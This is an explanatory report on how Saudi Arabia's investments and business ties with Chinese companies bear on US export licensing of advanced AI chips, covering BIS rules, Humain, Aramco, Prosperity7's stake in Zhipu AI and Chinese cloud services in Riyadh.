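# Saudi Arabia's ties with China and US licensing of advanced AI chips

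## Why would a chip buyer's ties to China matter to a US export licence?

Saudi Arabia is building an artificial intelligence industry on chips that US companies design, and it cannot buy the best of them without the US government's permission. Its state funds and oil company also invest in Chinese technology companies, and its AI company works with them. The US controls chip exports largely to keep China from obtaining the most powerful processors or the computing power they supply. Officials who receive a Saudi application therefore have to judge whether the buyer's dealings with China could defeat that purpose.

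In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved a chip sale to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. The approval covered chips with the computing power of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors, on condition that Humain met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025).

### The chips and the agency that licenses them

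An advanced AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple multiplications at once. Training and running a large AI model both consist mostly of such multiplications. Companies wire thousands of these chips together in data centres to work on one job.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the US export rules and decides which chips are fast enough to control. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) estimates a TPP of about 54,000 for the newer B300, the processor inside the GB300, and 3,888,000 for a full rack of 72 B300s.

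Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, but US rules still apply because they cover many goods that foreign factories make with US technology. According to BIS's *News and Updates*, the German company Bosch agreed in June 2026 to a penalty of about $36 million for shipping about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and car software to the Chinese technology company Huawei and its affiliates without the required licence between 2020 and 2024. The rules also apply after delivery, so a Saudi company that receives licensed chips remains subject to them for as long as it has the chips. They cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and what BIS calls a transfer (in-country), which can be a change of owner or, in some cases, only a change of use.

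An export licence is permission to send a controlled item to a named buyer, and BIS often attaches conditions. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS said it controls chips because large amounts of computing power can be used to train and run AI models that help a rival develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage or spread disinformation.

The United States may allow some advanced chips to be sold to China. In January 2026 BIS began to consider applications to sell China the Nvidia H200 and similar chips case by case, provided that the Chinese buyer screens its customers and an independent laboratory in the United States tests the product. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100. The B300's TPP is more than three times as high, so the chips that Saudi Arabia wants are well above the level that the US government has said it might license for direct sale to China.

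### Where the chips go and who receives them

A chip sale can need a US licence because of where the chips are going. US export rules sort countries into lettered and numbered groups. Group A:5 holds close partners. Group D holds countries that raise some concern, and its subgroups include D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. According to a legal note on Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' alerts, advanced AI chips need a licence if they are going to a country in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless that country is also in A:5 or the smaller partner group A:6.

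Saudi Arabia is in Groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 (missile technology), and in no part of Group A. The D:4 listing is the one that matters for chips. BIS's current country table, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, gives the kingdom two marks in Group D, and the 2011 edition has them under those two headings. BIS's announcements up to November 2026 include no change to the kingdom's status.

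Saudi Arabia needs a licence because it is on a missile list, where it had already been for more than ten years when the US began to restrict AI chips in October 2022. It would need the licence even if it had no ties with China. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries in the same position. The United Arab Emirates was also in D:3 and D:4 until July 2026, when BIS moved it to A:5. Ties with China matter at the next step, when officials decide whether to grant the licence. The Daily Upside, a business newsletter, wrote in May 2025 that the Biden administration had worried about China getting chips through go-betweens in the Gulf.

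That administration tried to replace the country lists with the much broader AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, sorted countries into tiers, and limited how much computing power many of them could buy. BIS never enforced it, announced in May 2025 that it would not, and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

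A separate requirement depends on who the recipient is. A company needs a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. A Shenzhen firm's subsidiary therefore needs a licence to receive a B300 even in a country that is on no list of concern.

BIS introduced this headquarters rule in November 2023, and the AI Diffusion Rule later folded it into the worldwide requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters asked whether the headquarters rule had lapsed too. BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that it still applied, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). In the same guidance, BIS let genuine data centre operators keep using chips they already had "until further notice".

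The two requirements overlap in Saudi Arabia, because every buyer there needs a licence wherever it is headquartered. The headquarters rule would matter more if the kingdom left Country Group D:4, because Chinese subsidiaries in Riyadh would still need licences while Saudi companies might not.

The headquarters rule depends on the parent of the company receiving the chips, not on what that company owns. A Saudi fund could therefore hold shares in a dozen Chinese AI companies without counting as Chinese under the rule. Saudi investments in China can influence an official's decision, but they do not trigger a licence requirement.

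BIS also restricts organisations by name, through the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send controlled items to a listed organisation, and BIS usually refuses it. Huawei is on the list, but firms outside China can be added too. *US to blacklist Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal, source says* (Reuters, 23 November 2026) reported that Washington was about to add Megaspeed, a chip company in Singapore, over its links to an espionage investigation.

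The Entity List limits what a Saudi company may pass to some Chinese partners, and the company could also be put on the list itself as a punishment. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* summarises a May 2025 warning from BIS that a foreign company could be added to the list for training an AI model for a client headquartered in China, if the model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

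### The Saudi companies and their owner

The buyer of the chips and the investors in China are mostly different companies, but they belong to the same state.

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), set up two of the companies relevant here. It launched Alat, which manufactures electronics, in 2024. In May 2025, just before President Trump's visit to Riyadh, it launched Humain to work on data centres, cloud services and AI models. The Daily Upside noted that Humain had large deals with the US chip designers Nvidia and AMD ready in time for the visit.

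Aramco is Saudi Arabia's national oil company. The Saudi state owns most of it directly, PIF holds a smaller stake, and the rest trades on the Saudi stock exchange. Aramco owns Prosperity7, a venture capital fund that buys stakes in young technology companies, including foreign ones. In October 2025, Aramco and PIF announced a preliminary agreement for Aramco to take a significant minority stake in Humain, with PIF keeping the majority.

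This structure makes "Saudi ties to China" harder to judge. A licence for Humain binds Humain but not Prosperity7, which has a different parent and buys no chips under that licence. Export rules do not settle whether Prosperity7's investments are relevant to whether Humain will guard its servers. One official could reasonably treat them as irrelevant. Another could reply that the same government backs both companies, and that its choices in one are evidence of what it would allow in the other.

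### Four ways in which a tie could matter

People may worry that a chip buyer with ties to China will divert the hardware, give Chinese customers remote access to it, or leak know-how, or that Saudi money and business will strengthen Chinese firms. An export licence can directly control diversion and remote access. It can also reduce leaks at the site where the chips are, but it can't directly control where Saudi money goes.

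#### Diversion

Diversion means moving a licensed chip to a person or place that the licence does not allow. A server bound for a data centre in Riyadh might be sent on to a buyer in Shenzhen. Chip-making equipment has also reached China through a third country. The US company Applied Materials sent machines to its South Korean subsidiary for assembly and then, without a licence, on to a Chinese company on the Entity List. In February 2026 it agreed to pay about $252 million, according to BIS.

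Chinese ties could make diversion easier by supplying willing buyers, shipping routes and people inside the company, though a thief or dishonest reseller can find a Chinese customer without them. Diversion is the danger that licences address best. A licence limits who may receive the chips, its conditions can require the buyer to account for them, and moving them elsewhere breaks US law. Detecting diversion depends on inspections and records.

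#### Remote access

A customer can use a chip over a network without possessing it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes remote access as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting it. The standard example is ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk's podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was a top customer of the US cloud companies Oracle and Google.

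For years, the export rules left a gap for rented computing capacity. WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS advice that selling such capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently rent them in nearby countries, and data centres multiplied in Malaysia and its neighbours. National Law Review points out that there was little reason to smuggle chips into China while renting them abroad seemed to be legal. Smuggling may therefore become more attractive where renting becomes harder.

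A Saudi data centre with Chinese tenants would give them computing power without moving any chips from the licensed site, so an inspector who counted the servers would find nothing wrong. BIS can address this by including limits on customers in a licence. Since November 2026, a general rule has also required a licence for chips going to foreign data centres that supply Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power.

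#### Leakage of know-how

Knowledge can still leak even if chips and computing power stay under control. Engineers who learn to connect, cool and maintain tens of thousands of processors take that skill to their next employer. A shared network or equipment from a Chinese supplier might also give an outsider access to the AI models and data on the machines.

Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research organisation RAND, gave an example of a chip buyer with ties to China on ChinaTalk. The Malaysian company YTL Power was building a data centre for a large cluster of Nvidia chips, and had also made a deal with GDS, a Chinese data centre operator that ran a facility across the street. Goodrich thought this raised "many red flags". He did not describe any actual leak, and leaks are generally much easier to suspect than to prove, because information can be copied without going missing.

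Licence conditions can limit who enters the licensed site and what equipment connects to the chips there. US rules also control some technical information in its own right, and can treat its release to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. But much of a data centre engineer's value is ordinary professional skill, and a licence for a shipment of chips cannot stop engineers from using that skill elsewhere. Conditions on one building also do not cover the rest of the company, where the same staff may work with Chinese suppliers every day.

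BIS has a different objection to Huawei's Ascend AI chips. In May 2025 it warned that using them anywhere "risks violating" US export rules, Mondaq reports. Its concern was that the chips might have been made in breach of US controls. A Saudi company that ran Ascend chips beside its Nvidia ones could be in trouble with Washington even if it leaked nothing.

#### Saudi money and markets

A tie can also help China without involving a US chip. If a Saudi fund buys new shares in a Beijing startup that trains language models, the startup can spend the money on researchers and computing power. A Saudi ministry's contract with a Chinese cloud company similarly gives the company revenue and a foreign customer to show to potential customers.

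BIS licenses exports, re-exports and transfers of controlled items, so its licensing power doesn't cover a Saudi share purchase in Beijing. US officials who want to influence such purchases have to bargain. They can delay or refuse chips for one Saudi company until another sells its Chinese holdings, or approve the chips in return for a promise to sell later. This gives the US some influence over Saudi investment for as long as the kingdom needs US approval for its next shipment.

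## Which Chinese companies and projects has Saudi state money gone into?

Saudi state money reaches Chinese companies mainly through PIF, the electronics manufacturer Alat, and Aramco and its venture fund. Most of the known investment has gone into oil refining, petrochemicals and one large deal with a computer maker. The known stakes in Chinese AI companies are much smaller, but one of those companies is now on the US Entity List. The largest figure in press coverage, $50 billion, comes from agreements that may never lead to investment.

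### PIF and the $50 billion

In August 2024 PIF signed six memoranda of understanding with Chinese financial institutions, "worth up to $50 billion". PIF named four large commercial banks (Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, China Construction Bank, and Industrial and Commercial Bank of China) and two state institutions that support Chinese exports, the Export-Import Bank of China and the insurer Sinosure.

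A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do, and it usually doesn't commit either of them to spend anything. The Edge Malaysia (2024) called these "preliminary agreements". The $50 billion was a maximum, about 5% of the $925 billion PIF then managed. It is unclear how much has since turned into loans or share purchases.

The stated aim of the memoranda was also to encourage capital flows in both directions, through debt as well as equity, so the whole sum can't be counted as Saudi money going to China. Banks mostly lend, and Sinosure insures Chinese companies that sell abroad. A Chinese bank's loan to PIF would count towards that aim, and so might a loan that helped a Saudi buyer pay for Chinese equipment.

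Some large Saudi-Chinese deals have been announced but not carried out. In June 2023 the Saudi investment ministry announced a $5.6 billion agreement with Human Horizons, a Chinese maker of electric cars. Human Horizons halted production in February 2024.

PIF had money in China before the memoranda. Al-Monitor's *Saudi PIF signs deals worth up to $50B with six Chinese institutions* (2024) described the fund as "already heavily invested" there, and PIF has offices in Hong Kong and Beijing. Its Chinese holdings are hard to add up from outside because its quarterly US filings cover only shares that trade in the United States. Those filings showed a holding in the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba, which PIF reported selling in the second quarter of 2025. Any shares it holds in Hong Kong or Shanghai, directly or through outside managers, would not appear in them.

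Some of PIF's firmest commitments to Chinese technology are for factories in Saudi Arabia. In July 2024 it signed joint venture agreements with the solar manufacturers JinkoSolar and TCL Zhonghuan and the wind turbine maker Envision, taking 40% of each venture. The two solar projects were planned to cost about $1 billion and $2 billion. Such ventures give the Chinese partners a subsidised base and a new market, and give PIF a factory and some of the skill needed to run it.

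PIF's deals mainly raise the concern about Saudi money and markets, more than the other three concerns about Chinese ties (diversion, remote access and leakage of know-how). A solar factory, for example, gives a Chinese company revenue but no access to Nvidia processors, and most of the know-how passes from the Chinese partner to the Saudi one.

### Alat's $2 billion for Lenovo

Alat is closer to the technology that worries Washington. Its planned business lines include PCs, networking equipment and semiconductors, according to Saudi Gazette's *Amit Midha appointed as global CEO of Alat* (2024), and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs its board. In May 2024, TIME reported that PIF had backed Alat with $100 billion and that Midha, its CEO, said it would divest from China if the US asked.

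Later the same month, Alat agreed to invest $2 billion in Lenovo, the world's largest maker of personal computers. Lenovo is incorporated and listed in Hong Kong and runs much of its business from Beijing.

Alat bought $2 billion of convertible bonds from Lenovo, a loan that Alat can choose to have repaid in Lenovo shares instead of cash. The bonds last three years and pay no interest. *Lenovo Expands Mideast Ties With $2 Billion Convertible Bond, Saudi Fund Deal* (Venkat and Qin) gives the initial conversion price as 10.42 Hong Kong dollars a share, 13.5% below the last closing price before the announcement. At that price, the bonds convert into about 1.5 billion shares. *Lenovo to Sell USD2 Billion of Convertible Bonds to Saudi Wealth Fund* (Tang 2024) puts this at 10.8% of Lenovo's equity after the bond sale.

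The discount helps explain why Alat would lend without interest. Lenovo's shares had closed at about 12.05 Hong Kong dollars, so the 1.5 billion shares that Alat was offered the right to buy for $2 billion were worth about $2.3 billion that day. If the share price rises, Alat can convert the loan into shares and keep the gain. If the price falls well below 10.42 Hong Kong dollars, Alat can ask for its $2 billion back and, provided that Lenovo can pay, lose only the interest it could have earned elsewhere.

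Until Alat converts its bonds, it is a creditor and has no votes at shareholder meetings. It may, however, propose a candidate for non-executive director, subject to the terms of the deal and the usual nomination process, according to Inc. Arabia's *Lenovo Partners with Saudi Alat in $2 Billion Bond Deal*. A non-executive director sees board papers and votes on strategy but does not manage the company. Even after conversion, Alat's stake would be far smaller than the roughly 30% owned by Lenovo's largest shareholder, the Beijing company Legend Holdings.

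Lenovo planned to use the money to repay debt and for working capital. This still helped the company as a whole, because it freed other cash that Lenovo could spend on research or factories.

The deal closed in January 2025, so the bonds fall due in January 2028 unless Alat converts them earlier. In return, Lenovo promised a regional headquarters in Riyadh and a factory in the kingdom. According to TelecomTV's *Lenovo and Alat Complete US$2 Billion Investment and Reach Strategic Collaboration Agreements*, Lenovo planned to make "millions of PCs and servers every year" there, set up local research and development teams, and begin production by 2026. Lenovo already had more than 30 manufacturing sites, in countries including the United States, Mexico, Hungary and China.

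The kind of server the factory makes matters because an AI server may hold eight or more advanced AI chips, while an ordinary server, such as one that runs a company's email, contains none. The firm that assembles an AI server also handles the chips before the customer does. The announced plan includes servers but does not specify AI servers. If Lenovo wanted to install controlled chips in Riyadh, it would need a US licence like anyone else there, and US officials could object to its Chinese headquarters. The factory would also need to control its stock of chips to prevent diversion, a concern that does not arise on a laptop line.

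Know-how is a more immediate concern, because a factory brings Lenovo's engineers and suppliers into the kingdom, and Alat was set up to build an electronics industry that would also attract US partners. Midha said in May 2024 that the US had "so far" asked for manufacturing and supply chains to be kept completely separate, which a Saudi company could do while owning a tenth of Lenovo.

### Dahua and the Entity List

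Alat's other well-known Chinese partner is Dahua, which makes surveillance cameras and software that analyses their footage. By May 2024 Alat had signed partnerships with Dahua, the US company Carrier and Japan's SoftBank to build plants in Saudi Arabia, according to Circuit's *PIF-backed tech fund Alat inks $2 billion Lenovo deal*. The partnerships did not involve buying shares in these companies. It is unclear how far the Dahua plant has progressed.

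BIS had put Dahua on the Entity List in October 2019, along with other Chinese companies and police bodies that it linked to repression and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Alat chose Dahua as a partner more than four years after that listing, so the partnership is a different kind of evidence from an investment in a company that the US lists later.

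The listing does not bar Alat from working with Dahua. A Saudi plant could legally make cameras from Chinese parts. The listing's restrictions would apply if the plant needed controlled US components and Dahua was to receive them.

The partnership gives Dahua a market outside China while the US and some of its allies are removing its equipment from government buildings. It could also create a security problem if the cameras monitored a data centre that holds licensed chips, because Dahua might supply the software updates and maintenance. Nobody has reported such a use. A licence condition could ban the cameras at the chip site without affecting the rest of the partnership.

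### Aramco's refineries in China

Aramco's business in China is much older than Saudi Arabia's AI plans, and its purpose is commercial. Demand for petrol may fall, so Aramco buys stakes in refineries and chemical plants that will keep buying its crude.

| Project or company | Main partners | Aramco's part | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujian refining and petrochemicals | Sinopec and Fujian province; ExxonMobil | 25% | Operating since 2009 |
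| Rongsheng Petrochemical | Rongsheng, a private company | 10%, for about $3.4 billion | Purchase completed July 2023 |
| Huajin Aramco, Liaoning province | Norinco (51%) and a local company (19%) | 30% | Construction began in 2023, for operation in 2026 |
| Gulei refinery, Fujian province | Sinopec and Fujian province | 25% | Construction began in November 2024, for operation by 2030 |
| SABIC Fujian petrochemicals | A provincial energy company | 51% through SABIC, in which Aramco owns 70% | Final decision to invest $6.4 billion in January 2024 |
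| Hengli, Shenghong and Yulong | The three companies or their owners | 10% of each proposed | Preliminary agreements in 2023 and 2024 |

In the Rongsheng deal, for example, Aramco paid 24.6 billion yuan for a tenth of the company and got a long-term agreement to supply 480,000 barrels of crude a day to a refining complex that Rongsheng controls. The supply contract was arguably worth more to Aramco than the shares. In 2024 the two companies also discussed a swap in which Rongsheng would buy half of an Aramco refinery at Jubail, on the Saudi coast, and Aramco would take up to half of a Rongsheng chemicals business.

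China is the largest customer for Saudi oil. In 2024 it imported about 1.57 million barrels a day from the kingdom, roughly a quarter of Saudi crude exports. That was down from about 1.7 million the year before, partly because Russian oil was cheaper.

None of the four concerns covers crude oil contracts very well, because selling oil does not transfer chips, computing power or data centre know-how. The contracts matter less directly. Saudi Arabia sells a quarter of its oil exports to China, which gives it a reason to listen when Beijing asks for something, and Beijing could one day ask for access to Saudi data centres. But China also needs the oil. US allies such as Japan and South Korea have large trade with China too, and a test that disqualified any chip buyer with a big Chinese customer would exclude much of the world.

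Norinco is a Chinese state company that makes weapons and runs petrochemical businesses. The US bars Americans from investing in its securities because of its part in China's military industry. Aramco is its minority partner in a refinery and chemicals complex that was to cost about $12 billion. An opponent of chip sales could say that Aramco has tied itself to a Chinese arms maker for decades. Aramco could reply that the venture refines oil, and that ExxonMobil has been Aramco's partner in a Chinese refinery since before anyone restricted AI chips. That reply seems right about technology transfer, but it leaves more doubt about how Aramco would behave if the Chinese state, which owns Norinco, put pressure on the joint business.

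### Prosperity7 and Zhipu AI

The Saudi investment in China that bears most directly on AI is a fairly small one in Zhipu AI, a Beijing company founded in 2019 that develops large language models called GLM. Many of these models are "open-weight", meaning that Zhipu publishes their trained parameters so that others can run and modify them on their own machines.

Citing people familiar with the unannounced deal, Bloomberg Law's *Saudi Fund Joins $400 Million Financing for China AI Firm Zhipu* (2024) reported in May that Aramco's venture fund Prosperity7 had joined a funding round that valued Zhipu at about $3 billion. The *Financial Times* had similar information from its own sources and described Prosperity7 as a minority investor, a description repeated in Zawya's *Aramco Ventures unit invests in $400mln funding round of China's Zhipu AI*. More than a year later, DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu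 AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO* named the fund among Zhipu's earlier backers. These reports are good evidence that Prosperity7 invested, but they don't firmly establish exactly how much.

The $400 million was the total for Zhipu's funding round. Firstpost's *Saudi Aramco-owned Prosperity7 venture capital invests $400 mn in Chinese AI firm* attributes the full amount to Prosperity7 in its headline, but its text describes the fund as joining a round of that size. If Prosperity7 had supplied the full amount, and the $3 billion valuation included the new money, it would have owned about 13% of Zhipu. Its actual stake was presumably well below that upper limit, since it was one of several investors.

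Prosperity7 was the only known backer of Zhipu that was itself a foreign company. Bloomberg Law called it the first known foreign firm to back a major Chinese developer of generative AI, and Firstpost, drawing on the *Financial Times*, called it Zhipu's "sole foreign investor". Both descriptions could have been true in May 2024, but the second depends on what counts as foreign. Zhipu's backers also included HongShan, the former Chinese arm of the US firm Sequoia Capital, and Hillhouse Investment. Both are run by managers with Chinese roots and have raised a lot of money from institutions abroad. Zhipu has since gone public, and anyone with a Hong Kong brokerage account can own its shares.

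#### How much the money mattered

Zhipu needed cash in 2024. It had revenue of 312 million yuan (about $43 million) and spent 2.2 billion yuan (about $300 million) on research and development. A $400 million round could pay for all of that research, and it equaled about a third of all the money Zhipu raised before its listing.

Zhipu soon raised similar sums from Chinese investors. DealStreetAsia reported that it raised 3 billion yuan ($419 million) in the first seven months of 2025, all from state investors linked to Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu, Beijing and Shanghai. Zhipu could therefore probably have found the money without Prosperity7. Saudi money may still have brought the round forward or improved its terms, and a foreign backer as well known as Aramco could help a young company find customers overseas.

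Zhipu had little sign of Saudi customers by mid-2025. About 85% of its revenue in the first half of that year came from models it installed on customers' own systems. Mainland China accounted for 88% of those sales and Southeast Asia for 11%, leaving about 1% for all other regions, including the Gulf. Zhipu did not break down its smaller cloud business by country.

#### What changed when BIS listed Zhipu

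BIS added Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries to the Entity List in January 2025, about eight months after the reports of Prosperity7's investment. BIS said the companies advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating AI research.

Prosperity7 could legally keep its shares after the listing. Separate US outbound investment rules that took effect the same month limit what Americans can put into Chinese AI developers, but they do not generally bind a Saudi fund investing Saudi money. For an official judging a Saudi chip application, however, the listing turned an ordinary venture deal into a link with a company that the US government had publicly associated with the Chinese military.

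Zhipu has said that the listing did it no material harm, because it had not relied on items that US export rules cover. Even if that is right, Zhipu may have used rented US chips, since renting them did not count as an export.

#### What a minority stake gives the investor

A small shareholder has a claim on a company's future profits and can vote in proportion to its shares, but it can't order the company to publish a model, turn away a military customer or hand over its source code. Investors in private companies often negotiate extra rights, such as access to accounts or a veto over certain decisions. Zhipu's early investors could in some circumstances make the company buy back their shares, but their special rights ended when it listed, leaving Prosperity7 with the same rights per share as any member of the public. Shortly before the listing, Zhipu's founders and their allies, who voted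 together, controlled about 33% of the shares.

The Aramco fund's stake in Zhipu also doesn't entitle the company to anything in Saudi Arabia, including time on Humain's chips. The investment could make it easier for Zhipu to request that time, through introductions and a shared interest in its success, so a concern about money might grow into one about remote access. But a Chinese company with no Saudi shareholder could ask to rent the same chips, and a rule on customers would have to address both cases.

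#### The stock market listing

Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 under its formal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. It was the first developer of large language models to go public, according to *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* (Lv, 2026). The shares closed their first day at 130.60 Hong Kong dollars, which valued the company at $7.4 billion.

Six months later, on 8 July, Zhipu offered 19.8 million new shares at 1,588 to 1,698 Hong Kong dollars each, hoping to raise about $4 billion for research and other purposes, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026). That range was 7% to 13% below the day's close, which must have been about 1,825 Hong Kong dollars, or 14 times the price at the end of the first day. If the number of shares had not changed since then, Zhipu would have been worth about $100 billion.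 A stake that Prosperity7 bought at a $3 billion valuation would have risen greatly in value, even after later share issues diluted it.

Lock-up agreements usually prevent early investors in a newly listed company from selling their shares for a time. Chan (2026), in *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end*, reported on 7 July that lock-ups were ending at Zhipu and its rival MiniMax. It is not clear whether Prosperity7 has sold.

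The listing makes it easier for Prosperity7 to divest, because it no longer needs to find a private buyer. But if it sells its shares on the exchange, another investor pays Prosperity7, and Zhipu keeps the cash it received in 2024. A sale demanded by the US would end Saudi Arabia's financial interest in Zhipu and discourage further funding. It would do very little to slow Zhipu itself, which can seek $4 billion from public investors.

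### Other stakes in AI and robotics

Prosperity7 had backed Chinese technology companies before Zhipu. In 2022 it joined Temasek and SoftBank in a round of about $150 million for JAKA Robotics, a Shanghai company whose robot arms work alongside people in factories. The same year it led a $35 million investment in Insilico Medicine, which has a base in Hong Kong and uses AI to look for new drugs.

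NEOM, the PIF-owned company behind the planned city of the same name, agreed in October 2023 to invest $100 million in Pony.ai, a developer of self-driving taxis with large operations in China, and to form a joint venture with it in the region. Pony.ai listed on Nasdaq the following year.

This list is probably incomplete, because private investments often become known only through a leak or a stock market listing, and Saudi Arabia has several other state funds. Most of the known deals are shares of funding rounds worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while Aramco paid $3.4 billion for its 10% stake in Rongsheng.

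The size of each investment is a poor indicator of how much it should concern an export official. A company that makes robot arms can use a Saudi investor's money without using controlled chips, but a language model developer wants as much computing power as it can get, and the investor's sister company may be able to rent it that power.

Some AI links between the two countries are not investments. In September 2026, Humain launched an Arabic model that MiniMax had developed for it on commission, according to Alwakad (2026). Humain is a customer in that deal, which does not require it to own a stake in MiniMax.

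### Aramco becomes an owner of the chip buyer

Aramco, one of the companies with the most conspicuous Chinese investments, owns 49% of Humain, the chip buyer. Until 2026, Humain could be defended on the grounds that those companies were its affiliates and did not own it, but Aramco's stake makes that harder to argue.

Aramco's preliminary agreement to buy into Humain came in October 2025, a few weeks before the US approved chips for the company. PIF said then that the deal depended on final contracts and regulatory approvals. It closed on 1 November 2026. Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) reported that Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with AI and digital assets, while PIF keeps 51%. US officials could therefore have known in November 2025 that Aramco planned to buy in, but Aramco was not yet a shareholder.

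Aramco's 49% stake in Humain is very different from Prosperity7's holding in Zhipu. PIF can outvote Aramco on ordinary matters, but a 49% owner can often block major changes to a company, which usually need more than a simple majority. Aramco is also set to be a large customer, with plans to use Humain's services across its operations, and both shareholders will contribute staff, according to EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026).

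Aramco is now an owner of both Prosperity7, which has a stake in the blacklisted Chinese AI developer Zhipu, and Humain, which has US licenses for advanced chips. This does not prove that Humain will share anything with Zhipu, but it gives Aramco's board an interest in the success of both companies. It also means US officials can negotiate with just one company if they want one tie cut in exchange for the other.

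The assets Aramco contributed to Humain could raise a separate licensing question. Gulf News' *Oil giant Aramco takes 49 per cent stake in Saudi AI company* describes them as "AI, compute and digital assets". If the computing equipment included advanced US chips, giving it to Humain could count as a transfer that needs US permission. Ordinary servers would be much less of a problem. Software also matters, because Aramco has used models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

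As a customer, Aramco could make Humain less dependent on Chinese business. Humain wants 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030, and EnterpriseAM reports that it plans to sign up customers, then borrow against their contracts. Humain would not need foreign tenants for any capacity Aramco takes for its oilfields, and it should find it easy to borrow against a long contract with one of the world's richest companies.

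The same arrangement could also bring in Chinese users through Aramco's joint ventures in China. If Aramco offered Humain's computing power to the refinery in Liaoning to predict equipment failures or plan production, the user would be a company headquartered in China and majority-owned by Norinco, even though the request had come through a Saudi shareholder. Aramco has not announced such a plan. Humain would need to know which legal entity was using its chips, and it could not determine that from the Aramco name on the account alone.

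## What Chinese cloud services and AI models run inside Saudi Arabia?

Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have set up cloud services in Saudi Arabia, and ByteDance is preparing one with a Saudi telecoms company. Chinese AI models also run on machines that Saudi companies control. Aramco has installed a DeepSeek model, and Humain commissioned an Arabic model from MiniMax. But the processors in Humain's data centres come from US companies.

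An AI service has four layers, and a Chinese company can supply one without supplying the others. The chips do the calculations. Network equipment connects the chips to each other and the data centre to its customers. The cloud operator runs the machines, decides who may rent them and stores the customers' data. The model is the set of trained parameters used to answer questions. US export rules control chips tightly, but a Saudi company needs no US licence to download a Chinese model.

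### Huawei Cloud in Riyadh

Huawei opened its Riyadh cloud region in September 2023. A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area from which a provider rents out computing power, storage and software. Nearby customers get faster responses than they would from servers abroad. According to Huawei (2023), the Riyadh region stores data locally to comply with Saudi rules and has three "availability zones", separate sites that back each other up.

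Al-Monitor's *China’s Huawei opens cloud data center in Riyadh to grow MENA footprint* (2023) reported that Huawei said in February 2023 it would invest $400 million in the region over five years. That would pay for a solid commercial cloud but not for a very large AI cluster. If one of Nvidia's best processors costs roughly $40,000, $400 million would buy about 10,000 of them, with nothing left for buildings or staff, whereas the US approved the equivalent of 35,000 for Humain in a single decision.

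Huawei wanted government customers above all. One of its officials said at the opening that the cloud region would support Saudi government services, as well as Arabic language models and other AI applications. The Saudi vice minister of communications, Haitham Al-Ohali, called Huawei "a proud partner in our country's technological progress". Firstpost's *Huawei opens new data centre in Riyadh* (2023) reports that Huawei's cloud business had more than 200 government-related clients, over 30 in finance and over 150 internet companies. Those figures cover all of West Asia, so it is unclear how many of these clients are Saudi agencies.

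Chinese companies are another group of customers. At the launch, Huawei announced a programme to help them enter the Saudi market and find local partners. It also promised to train 200,000 developers in the kingdom within five years. Those developers would learn cloud computing on Huawei's tools and may prefer them in their next job.

#### What chips does it use?

Huawei has not said which processors the Riyadh region contains. It planned to use the region to offer its Pangu models, which it sells to banks, manufacturers and government bodies. Huawei relies on its own Ascend AI processors for its AI services in China, so it probably uses them for Pangu in Riyadh as well, though this is only an inference.

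If it is right, a Saudi ministry could be using Ascend chips without having bought any. BIS's warning against using Ascend chips is harder to apply to a ministry that rents a translation service without knowing what hardware it runs on than to a company that buys a rack of the chips.

Huawei needs a licence to lawfully obtain advanced US chips for Riyadh, and it has almost no chance of getting one because it is on the Entity List. Even if it were removed from the list, the headquarters rule and Saudi Arabia's place in Country Group D:4 would each still require a licence. A Saudi company that had imported chips under its own licence would also need US permission to transfer them to Huawei.

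#### Huawei equipment in the phone networks

Huawei also works on Saudi Arabia's networks, and has done so for much longer. It set up its Saudi business in 2002 and later helped build the kingdom's 5G networks.

Humain has promised Washington not to buy Huawei equipment, but it does not control what equipment Saudi phone companies already own, so data travelling between Humain and a customer may pass through Huawei hardware. Encryption would hide the content of that traffic, but not its volume or timing. The risk is modest, and it also exists in the many other countries where carriers bought from Huawei.

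### Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance

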